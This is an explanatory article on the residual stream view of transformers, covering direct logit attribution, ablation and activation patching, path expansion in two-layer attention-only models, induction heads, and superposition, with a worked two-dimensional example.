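# The residual stream view of transformers: how components add to a shared vector, and when this misleads about which ones matter

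## What the residual stream is and how it turns a transformer into a sum

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that might come next. Between input and output, it keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the text. Each layer adds to that vector rather than overwriting it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream.

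Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave it this name in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They preferred the name to the usual word, "embedding", partly because the vector often carries information about tokens other than the one at its own position. The name has since spread to engineering documents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a "residual stream dimension of 2880" for both models without defining the term.

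The idea matters most in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. If the last vector is a sum, researchers can split it by component and see how much each one added to the score of a given word. Elhage and colleagues present this as a mathematically equivalent rewriting of the standard equations, so the split loses no accuracy. But the size of a term can overstate or understate the importance of the component that produced it, and the equations show most of the reasons.

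### From text to vectors and back

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each vocabulary entry. The length of these vectors is the model's width. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has a width of 768 and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). GPT-2 also adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Most newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which put position information into the attention computation rather than the stream (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026).

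Each layer then has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention head at position $i$ computes a query vector from the stream there, and a key vector from the stream at $i$ and at every earlier position. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These weights $a_{ij}$ say how much the head draws from each position $j$. What it draws is a value vector, which an output matrix then maps back to the width of the stream:

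$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \tilde{x}_j$$

Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$. The query and key weights determine which positions the head attends to, and together they form its QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from those positions, and is called its OV circuit.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length.

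Both kinds of layer read a normalised copy of the stream. RMSNorm, common in recent models, divides the vector by its root mean square $\sigma(x)$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing and adds a learned bias at the end. The layers need some rescaling because the stream's norm grows with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes this growth to the increasing number of vectors added to the stream.

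After the last layer, the model normalises the stream one final time and applies the unembedding, a matrix with one vector per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's unembedding vector is that token's logit, or raw score, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore often measure a logit difference, the gap between the scores of two tokens, such as a right and a wrong answer.

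### The update and the sum

Write $x_l$ for the stream at one position as it enters layer $l$, $a_l$ for what the attention layer adds there, and $m_l$ for what the MLP adds. The layer's whole effect on the stream is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + m_l$$

In most models, the MLP's input includes attention's output from the same layer, so $m_l$ is a function of $x_l + a_l$. In GPT-J, one normalisation feeds attention and the MLP in parallel, so neither receives the other's output from that layer (*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, 2026). The update has the same form in both designs.

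Substituting the equation into itself, layer by layer, gives the stream after $L$ layers:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \left( a_l + m_l \right)$$

The last vector at a position is the embedding plus everything the layers wrote there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still starts from this unrolled equation.

Two properties follow. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative, which gives the stream something of the character of a memory; interpretability researchers call this cancelling erasure. And the individual coordinates have no special meaning in principle. Someone could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in step, and get the same model. Elhage and colleagues express this by denying the stream a "privileged basis". (They set normalisation aside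 here, as most such analyses do.)

The attention term splits further. Textbook descriptions make this hard to see, because they stack the results of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one for each head. Multiplying a row of blocks by a stack of vectors means multiplying each block by its own vector and adding the products:

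$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a vector of 64 numbers. Software stacks these into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a single output matrix, because one large multiplication runs faster than 12 small ones. The matrix can be split into 12 blocks of 768 by 64, one per head, so the result is the same as if each head had its own output matrix and added to the stream separately.

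In the larger gpt-oss model, though, even the heads of a single layer cannot all write to separate parts of the residual stream. Each layer has 64 heads with 64 dimensions each, for a total of 4,096 output dimensions, but the stream has only 2,880.

An MLP splits by the same argument, applied to its second matrix. Each of the numbers in its long middle list belongs to one neuron, and each neuron owns one vector in the second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer's output as

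$$m = \sum_{u} n_u\, w_u, \qquad n_u = g(v_u \cdot \tilde{x})$$

where $v_u$ holds the neuron's input weights, $g$ is the nonlinear function, $n_u$ is the neuron's activation and $w_u$ is its output vector. Training fixes $w_u$. For any input the neuron can only write more or less of that one vector, or, if $g$ allows negative values, its opposite. A head has more freedom, since the direction it writes changes with what it copies. Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which the activation is a product of two reads, but it still multiplies a fixed vector and the split survives.

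In GPT-2 small, the sum at each position has 158 terms: a token embedding, a position embedding, and the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Splitting each MLP into its 3,072 neurons raises the count to 37,010. A few constant bias vectors are also added.

### Exact terms that depend on each other

The sum is exact. Adding up all the outputs recorded during one run of the model gives the final vector, apart from rounding error.

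But the terms depend on one another. What an MLP writes in layer 8 depends on everything that heads and MLPs wrote in layers 0 to 7. This dependence is nonlinear because of the softmax inside attention, the function $g$ inside the MLP, and the division by the scale in every normalisation. The compact equation doesn't show these dependences, because $a_l$ and $m_l$ are written as single symbols. The sum therefore fully describes a completed run, but it can't be used to work out what the other 157 terms would have been if one of them had been different.

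The final normalisation adds a smaller complication. With RMSNorm, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot \frac{G\, x_L}{\sigma(x_L)} = \frac{1}{\sigma(x_L)} \sum_{c} u_t \cdot G\,c$$

where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector, $G$ the learned gain, and $c$ runs over all the vectors in the sum. The right-hand side looks like a separate contribution from every component. Yet $\sigma(x_L)$ depends on all of them together, so the logits are not a linear function of the component outputs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out what restores linearity: holding the scale at the value it took in the actual run. Under that condition each component has a well-defined share of the logit,

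$$\text{DLA}(c, t) = \frac{u_t \cdot G\,c}{\sigma(x_L)}$$

and this share is its direct logit attribution, or DLA. LayerNorm changes little. Subtracting the average is itself a linear step that applies to each component separately, and the learned bias becomes one more constant term. For a logit difference, the difference of the two unembedding vectors takes the place of $u_t$. Ferrando and colleagues show that the same formula works at finer grain, for a single neuron or for the part of a head's output that came from one particular earlier token.

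DLA gives an exact breakdown of the logit the model produced, because the normalisation scale had only one value in that run. Using DLA to predict what would happen without a component assumes that the scale would stay fixed, but removing a vector from the sum usually changes the length of what is left, and therefore the scale. Researchers have tested how much this matters by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without any normalisation. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that this raised the loss of the largest model, GPT-2 XL, by only 0.03. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the gap between the DLA of heads and their measured direct effect disappeared in the altered GPT-2 small.

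DLA has a larger limitation, which handling the scale differently can't fix. The sum for a prediction includes only what components wrote at the position where the model makes that prediction. A neuron that wrote something essential ten tokens earlier therefore has no term in the sum. Its output can reach the prediction only if an attention head copies it to that position, and DLA then credits the head.

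### Direct, indirect and total effects

Researchers learn what a component does beyond its own term in the sum by changing its output and watching how the rest of the model responds. McGrath and colleagues borrow definitions for this from causal inference. Let $z$ be the component's normal output, $z'$ a replacement, $M(z)$ the outputs of all later components in response to $z$, and $Y$ the score of interest.

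- The total effect is $Y(z', M(z')) - Y(z, M(z))$. The component changes and everything after it may respond.
- The direct effect is $Y(z', M(z)) - Y(z, M(z))$. The component changes while all others keep their original outputs.
- The indirect effect is $Y(z, M(z')) - Y(z, M(z))$. The later components behave as if the change had happened, while the component's own term in the sum stays as it was.

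When the final scale is fixed, $Y$ is a sum, and the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. If the scale can change, this equality is only approximate.

If we replace a component's output with zero and hold everything else fixed, including the normalization scale, the logit changes by exactly minus the component's direct logit attribution (DLA). DLA therefore measures a component's direct effect but not its indirect effect. McGrath and colleagues add that every change in the logits must ultimately come through some component's direct effect. An early head with a DLA near zero can still have a large total effect by changing what later components write.

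Replacing a component's output is called ablation, and the result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which removes what is specific to the current text and keeps whatever the component always writes. Resample ablation uses the output from a run on one other input. Noise ablation uses the output from a run on an input with random noise added. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so some of the damage may be due more to the unusual state than to the loss of the component. Resampled outputs are realistic but vary a good deal from one draw to the next, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over several.

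Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, a more general technique. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input. (They list causal tracing and interchange intervention among its other names.) *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, runs it on the second to confirm that it answers "Rome", and then runs the second again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If the answer doesn't move, *PatchLens* concludes that the information was elsewhere, though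 a later component that counteracts the patch would produce the same result.

Patching also works in two directions. An experimenter can put an activation from the correct run into a corrupted one, to test whether the component is enough to restore the answer, or put a corrupted activation into the correct run, to test whether the model needs the component to get the answer right. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and corruption methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Plain patching measures a component's total effect, because everything downstream can respond to the change. To isolate the direct effect, researchers use path patching, which sends the changed output only to chosen recipients, for instance the unembedding alone.

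### An example with two numbers

These quantities can disagree even in a stream of width 2. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the first coordinate of the final vector is the logit of token A, and the second is the logit of token B. The score is the first coordinate minus the second. The model has an embedding, one attention layer with two heads, and then one MLP, with no normalisation.

| Component | Writes | Contribution | Writes without head 1 | Contribution |
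|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Head 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Head 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| MLP | (−1, 1) | −2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Sum | (3, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | −1 |

In the intact model, the contributions 1, 3, −1 and −2 add up to a score of 1, and head 1 is the strongest supporter of token A. Removing head 1 while freezing the MLP would lower the score by 3, to −2, and this drop is the direct effect. But the MLP reads the stream after head 1 has written to it, and in this model it writes (0, 1) when the head is gone, so the score falls by only 2, to −1. The indirect effect is +1 because the MLP lowers the score by 1 less without head 1's output.

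Such an MLP can be built from two neurons. Neuron 1's activation depends on the first coordinate and equals $\max(0, (x_1 - 1)/3)$, and the neuron writes in the direction (−1, 0). After the heads have written, the stream is (4, 1), so the activation is 1; without head 1, the stream is (1, 1) and the activation is 0. Neuron 2's activation depends on the second coordinate and is 1 in both cases, and the neuron writes (0, 1). Each neuron has a DLA of −1 in the intact model, so in a list of contributions they would appear to count equally against token A. But neuron 1 makes its contribution only in response to head 1's output, while neuron 2 makes the same contribution with or without head 1.

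If neuron 1 wrote (−3, 0) at full activation, it would erase the head's output. The final vector would be (1, 2) with or without head 1, so the head would have a direct contribution of 3 but no total effect. Self-repair would give the same result if a later component wrote nothing while head 1 was active and supplied the missing 3 when head 1 was ablated. McGrath and colleagues describe both patterns in a toy model with a single variable. Ablating the head is not enough to distinguish them, although the head's output reaches the score only under self-repair.

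The choice of ablation matters even here. If head 1 writes (2, 0) on the average input, mean ablation leaves most of its output in place, and the direct effect shrinks from −3 to −1. If the model normalises the final vector before the unembedding, removing the head also rescales the contributions of the remaining components, because it shortens that vector from √13 to √5.

### Where the additive stream came from

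The design is older than the transformer. Its inventors wanted to train deep networks, which used to get harder to optimise as layers were added. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, gave each layer a learned gate $T(x)$ between 0 and 1 and set its output to $H(x) \cdot T(x) + x \cdot (1 - T(x))$, a mixture of the transformed input and the unchanged input. They took the idea from the long short-term memory, an earlier network for sequences. On handwritten digits, plain networks trained markedly worse as depth increased from 10 to 100 layers, but highway networks did not. A 900-layer highway network was still training without signs of trouble when they wrote the paper.

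Residual networks, or ResNets, dropped the gates. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) computes each block's output as $F(x) + x$ but then applies a nonlinear function to the result, so the running vector does not pass through unchanged. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) moved that function to the start of the block. Because nothing is applied after the addition, the state at any depth is the input plus the $F(x)$ terms from all earlier blocks, as in the unrolled equation above. He and colleagues contrasted this sum with the state of an ordinary network, which is roughly a long product of matrices. The sum helps training because the error signal can travel backwards along a route that contains no weights.

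Their experiments suggest that this route is easily disrupted. A 110-layer ResNet had a 6.61% error rate on CIFAR-10, a small-image classification test. Halving both the carried vector and the block's output at every step raised the error rate to 12.35%, and placing a normalisation after the addition raised it to 8.17%. Removing every operation from the route except the additions lowered it to 6.37%.

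The original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition, as did BERT, an influential early language model. In such a model, every later normalisation rescales everything written before it, so the final vector is not a plain sum. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed why these models need a warm-up, a phase of training that starts with very small steps. They proved that the gradients near the output are large at the start of training. On German-to-English translation, the model scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without. Normalising before each read instead, with one extra normalisation at the end, kept the gradients well-behaved and made the warm-up unnecessary.

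GPT-2 already had this arrangement, and the gpt-oss models keep it. It was introduced to fix unstable training, but it also gives interpretability researchers a clean sum to work with. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) observes that nothing renormalises the stream between GPT-2's layers, so a disturbance introduced at one layer carries forward additively to the output. The disturbance also changes what later layers write, and those changes are added to the stream as well.

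The first experiments on how this structure affects the importance of single layers also came from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) noted that a signal can enter each block or skip it, so a network of $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ paths from input to output. They called this the unravelled view, and then deleted layers from trained networks. In VGG, a conventional network with a single path, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except for a modest drop in performance at the few blocks that shrink the image. With 10 blocks deleted, the error was still only around 0.2.

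Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another. However, each deletion was a zero ablation and measured a total effect, so the deleted blocks may contribute little, or they may contribute a good deal while other blocks make up for the loss.

The $2^n$ paths are also less exact than the terms of the sum. If a block is nonlinear, its output for $y + f(y)$ generally differs from the sum of its outputs for $y$ and $f(y)$. Each path has its own term only if the blocks are linear, and an attention-only transformer comes close to that once its attention weights are fixed.

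## A two-layer model written out as a sum of paths

Elhage and colleagues worked out this nearly linear case in full. Their models have at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and no MLPs, so only the embedding and the attention heads write to the stream. They call removing the MLPs a very dramatic simplification and regard their other changes as superficial. They leave out biases because ordinary weights can do the same job if one coordinate of the stream always equals 1. They ignore normalisation because all of it except the division by the scale can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Most of their models have 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, so the stream is 768 dimensions wide.

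### One layer

Let $t_i$ be the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, $W_E$ the embedding matrix, and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. A transformer with no layers computes the logits $W_U W_E\, t_i$. Its only input is the current token, so the most it can learn is how often one token follows another. The same product appears as a term in the equation for every larger transformer, where it is called the direct path. There it often represents pairs that general rules of grammar don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

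One attention layer adds one vector per head. Write $W_{OV}^h$ for the product $W_O W_V$ of head $h$, and $a^h_{ij}$ for its attention weights. The logits at position $i$ become

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

Multiplying out the layers turns the model into a sum in which each term is a path from the input tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. In a one-layer model, the paths match the components exactly. The direct path is the embedding's direct logit attribution, and each other path is the attribution of one head.

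A head's term depends on two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first is the OV circuit with the embedding and unembedding included, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, which gives the change in every logit when the head attends fully to a given token. The second is the QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, where $W_{QK}^h = W_Q^\top W_K$. It gives the attention score, before the softmax, for every pairing of a current token with an earlier one.

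The attention weights are the only nonlinear part of the equation. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposes running the model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and reusing them in the second. Every $a^h_{ij}$ is then a constant, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and each token adds its own vector regardless of the others. On the original text, both runs give the same logits. But if an experimenter changes a token in the second run, the result shows only what the new token contributes through the OV circuits, because the real model would also have changed its attention weights.

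Together the two tables describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Each consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose score rises, as in "keep … in mind". Because a head stores the two tables separately, it can't represent every combination of skip-trigrams. If one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", then "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also raise the scores for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights.

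Most heads in their one-layer model copy, meaning they raise the score of whatever token they attend to. The researchers detect copying from the eigenvalues of the OV table, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it leaves in place. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that groups of tokens raise their own scores, and by this test 10 of the 12 heads copy. The test is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

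Skip-trigrams don't cover everything a one-layer model can do. The softmax makes earlier tokens compete for attention, so if a head scores one token far above all the others, that token's presence stops the head from copying what it otherwise would have from the rest. No single table entry records this effect, and freezing the attention weights hides it. The tables are also too large to read in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, whose workings are clear but which is far too large to keep in mind.

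### Two layers

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a stream to which the first layer's heads have already written. What a second-layer head copies is therefore a mixture of token embeddings and first-layer outputs. With all attention weights frozen, the expansion contains the direct path, one term for each head in either layer, and one further term for every pair:

$$\sum_{h_2} \sum_{h_1} \sum_{j \le i} \left(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\right)_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_j$$

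Here $A^h$ is the matrix of head $h$'s attention weights. Each pair of heads acts like a single head, called a "virtual attention head". Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If both heads attend to the previous token, the pair copies from two tokens back.

With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 two-head paths, or 169 terms in all. The sum over components has only 25 terms because it combines everything a second-layer head writes into one. That term covers 13 paths, one for the embeddings the head copied and one for each first-layer head whose output it copied. Direct logit attribution therefore credits the second-layer head with material that came from the first layer, while path expansion lists each pair of heads separately. Listing every path soon becomes impractical,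 since an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion.

### How a later head reads an earlier one

The matrix products in these terms are virtual weights. Since components only add to the stream, a later component's input weights act directly on what an earlier component wrote. Multiplying the later input matrix by the earlier output matrix gives the effective connection between the two components, however many layers separate them. An attention head has three input matrices, so it can read an earlier head's output in three ways.

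| Name | The later head reads through its | What changes | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | query | where it looks | $W_{QK}^{h_2\top} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
| K-composition | key | where it looks | $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
| V-composition | value | what it copies | $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |

Only V-composition creates virtual heads. Q- and K-composition change the attention weights instead. In the second layer, the query and key sides of an attention score are each a sum of 13 parts (the embedding and 12 head outputs), so a single score has 169 terms. These terms are all inside the softmax, and none of them appears in the expansion of the logits once the attention weights are frozen.

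To find out which heads read which, Elhage and colleagues score each pair by the size of the product relative to its factors:

$$\frac{\lVert M W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

Here $M$ is the later head's matrix from the table, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The researchers then subtract the score that random matrices of the same shape would get. In a stream of width 768, this baseline score is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

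The paper's original figure showed a very simple model in which several second-layer heads read one first-layer head through their keys, and no other pair of heads had a notable score. The figure was partly wrong because the code had reordered the matrices in each product before taking the norm, a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. In a published correction, Chris Olah, a co-author, reported that the connection to that first-layer head was as important as before, but that two of the second-layer heads also read another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

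Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that even a correct score gives extra weight to the directions in which the matrices are strongest. Two 64-dimensional heads that share all 64 directions at equal strength score only 0.125, while two heads whose weights act almost entirely along one shared direction can score close to 1. The paper's alternative ignores strength and measures only how much the two sets of directions overlap. They compared both measures in another two-layer attention-only model, where two first-layer heads are known to feed a particular second-layer head. The overlap measure clearly identified both of these connections. The original score was high for only one of them and was noisier for the other head pairs.

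### The induction head

The second-layer heads with high K-composition all have the same function. When the current token has occurred before, they find the token that followed it last time and predict that it will follow again. Elhage and colleagues named them induction heads.

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* has a convenient example. A text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and, some sentences later, breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". The tokeniser splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley", so the right next token is "ley". The standard account has four steps:

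1. At the position of the first "ley", a first-layer head attends to the previous token, "urs", and writes a transformed copy of it to the stream. This is the previous-token head.
2. At the second "urs", where the text ends, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "urs".
3. At the first "ley", the induction head's key contains what the previous-token head wrote there, which is also "urs". Query and key match, so the head attends to this position.
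4. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "ley".

Without the first step, the key at "ley" would contain only "ley", and a query for "urs" would match the earlier "urs" itself rather than the token after it. The previous-token head is therefore essential to the prediction, but the sum shows no contribution from it, because it wrote its output many tokens before the end of the text and the induction head used that output only to determine where to attend. Path expansion doesn't fix this, because the logit term for this pair of heads describes what the induction head copied from the previous-token head's output. That is information about "urs", and the prediction needs "ley".

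Elhage and colleagues tested their account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier match. When these heads find no earlier match, they attend to the first token of the text and do nothing. The second test examined eigenvalues. Induction requires the OV circuit to copy tokens and the virtual weights from the previous-token head to the induction head's key to match each token with itself. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in every induction head they did. A high K-composition score would not have guaranteed this, because it measures only the size of a product. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains the matching in terms of features. The previous-token head converts a feature meaning "this is X" into one meaning "the previous token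 was X", and the induction head pairs each "the previous token was X" feature with the "this is X" feature for the same token.

Other models can build the same behaviour differently. The models in *A Mathematical Framework* add position information only when computing queries and keys, which keeps it out of the stream. For models whose stream does contain positions, such as GPT-2, *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version that uses Q-composition. A first-layer head finds the earlier copy of the current token and writes that copy's position into the stream, and the induction head uses this position in its query.

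A stricter test showed that the four-step account is incomplete. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used a two-layer attention-only model with 8 heads per layer and selected texts ending in tokens for which induction is often helpful. The model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the token that came next, was 0.160 on these texts. It rose to 0.213 when the experimenters replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from other texts. They then ran the induction heads on the original text, replacing only the inputs that the account treats as irrelevant with inputs from other texts. This recovered only 35% of the difference in loss.

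They also restricted the three inputs one at a time. Taking values only from the embeddings recovered 90%, and taking keys only from the previous-token head recovered 79%. Taking queries only from the embeddings recovered just 51%, so the account of the query was the weakest part. Several first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token or to earlier copies of it, and the induction heads also use the output of those heads. A revised account that included these heads, and let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens, recovered 86%. A less specific version recovered 91%. The basic mechanism still holds, but even in a model with 16 heads, more heads contribute to it than the previous-token head and the induction heads.

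*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads in larger models by what they do on repeated random tokens, because MLPs and many layers make the weights hard to analyse. The paper reports such heads in models of many sizes and argues that they may account for most of a model's ability to predict better as the text gets longer. Ablations in small models support this, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

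### Measuring the paths by repeated runs

The original figure suggested that V-composition played almost no part in the two-layer model. But the model has 144 virtual heads, and they might still matter together even if each one is weak. Nobody can ablate them directly, because a virtual head exists only in the equation and its output never appears as a separate vector while the model runs. Elhage and colleagues found a way around this that uses only ordinary runs of the model:

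1. Run the model normally and save all attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. The logits now come from the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same weights forced. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Every head computed that saved output from the embeddings only, so the logits now include the direct path and the single-head paths.
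4. Repeat the last step. The second-layer outputs added this time also reflect what the first layer wrote, so the virtual heads come in.

For a two-layer model, the fourth run gives the same logits as the first. The difference in loss between successive runs measures how much each longer class of path improves the predictions. Deeper models need one more run for each additional layer, which takes far less computation than evaluating trillions of paths one by one.

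In this model the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the direct path and the single heads, mainly those in the second layer, should be studied first. They suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, partly because there are so many of them and partly because a full head is poorly suited to small jobs such as passing on the tense of a verb.

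The ranking measures only what heads copy. Every run uses the attention weights from the normal run, and the previous-token head had already influenced those weights. Its largest contribution therefore stays in place throughout the experiment, and the resulting improvement is credited to the second-layer heads. The researchers warn that the result doesn't measure Q- and K-composition, but add that variants of the algorithm could isolate them.

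### More neurons than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues compared the number of dimensions in the stream with the number of components that use it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream. If each layer has four neurons per stream dimension, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream, and the same number have yet to read from it. Attention heads use the stream too. But the researchers also found that in wide models the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for other information.

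A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. To carry more separate pieces of information than that, a model has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A component that reads along one direction then also picks up a little of the information along the directions that overlap it, so some virtual weights connect unrelated pieces of information.

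Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with an MLP, a width of 256 and no normalisation. They replaced the MLP with a close approximation built from 4,096 more interpretable features, then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. For example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the largest direct-path weight from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but other paths usually outweigh it.

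As in this example, the size of a virtual weight was generally a poor guide to its usefulness. Turner and colleagues instead ranked the weights by their measured effect on the output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01, in a model whose training loss was about 3.33. Removing the smallest 70% did much more damage. The weights with the largest effects were nearly all helpful, but many helpful and harmful ones were mixed together among those with smaller effects.

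Elhage and colleagues also guessed that, because space in the residual stream is limited, some components free up dimensions by deleting old information. They had seen MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so each neuron writes roughly the negative of what it reads. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, which would have a similar effect. The researchers called these observations hints and noted that such components might delete information only in certain contexts. Later work tested the idea on individual heads.

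### Rotating the stream

Virtual weights have an advantage over the stream's own coordinates: rotating the stream leaves them unchanged. This is also why the stream has no privileged basis. Take any rotation $R$, a matrix for which $R^\top R$ is the identity, and replace every output matrix $W_O$ with $R W_O$ and every input matrix $W_I$ with $W_I R^\top$. The embedding counts as an output matrix here and the unembedding as an input matrix. The stream vector $x$ becomes $Rx$ at every layer, but the virtual weights stay the same:

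$$(W_I R^\top)(R W_O) = W_I W_O$$

The attention weights and logits therefore stay the same too. But rotating the MLP neuron activations would change the output, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Real normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by its own gain, so rotating a full model requires first folding those gains into the matrices that read from the residual stream. The proof also doesn't establish which of the equivalent versions training produces, and measurements on trained models have found coordinates that stand out.

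### What the expansion leaves unexplained

Normalisation, which this model leaves out, makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Each read divides the stream by a scale that depends on the text, so these paths are divided by different amounts. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, including for virtual heads built from different layers.

They consider the MLPs a much larger gap. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. The share open to their method is smaller than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs. Path expansion does reach a neuron's input. In a one-layer transformer with an MLP, the inputs to all the neurons at position $i$, before the nonlinear function, are

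$$W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

where $W_I$ holds the neurons' input weights. This is the equation for the one-layer logits with $W_I$ in place of $W_U$. On the output side, the product of the unembedding and the MLP's output matrix gives the effect of each neuron in the last layer on every logit. The nonlinear function between input and output stops anyone from multiplying the two halves together into a single path.

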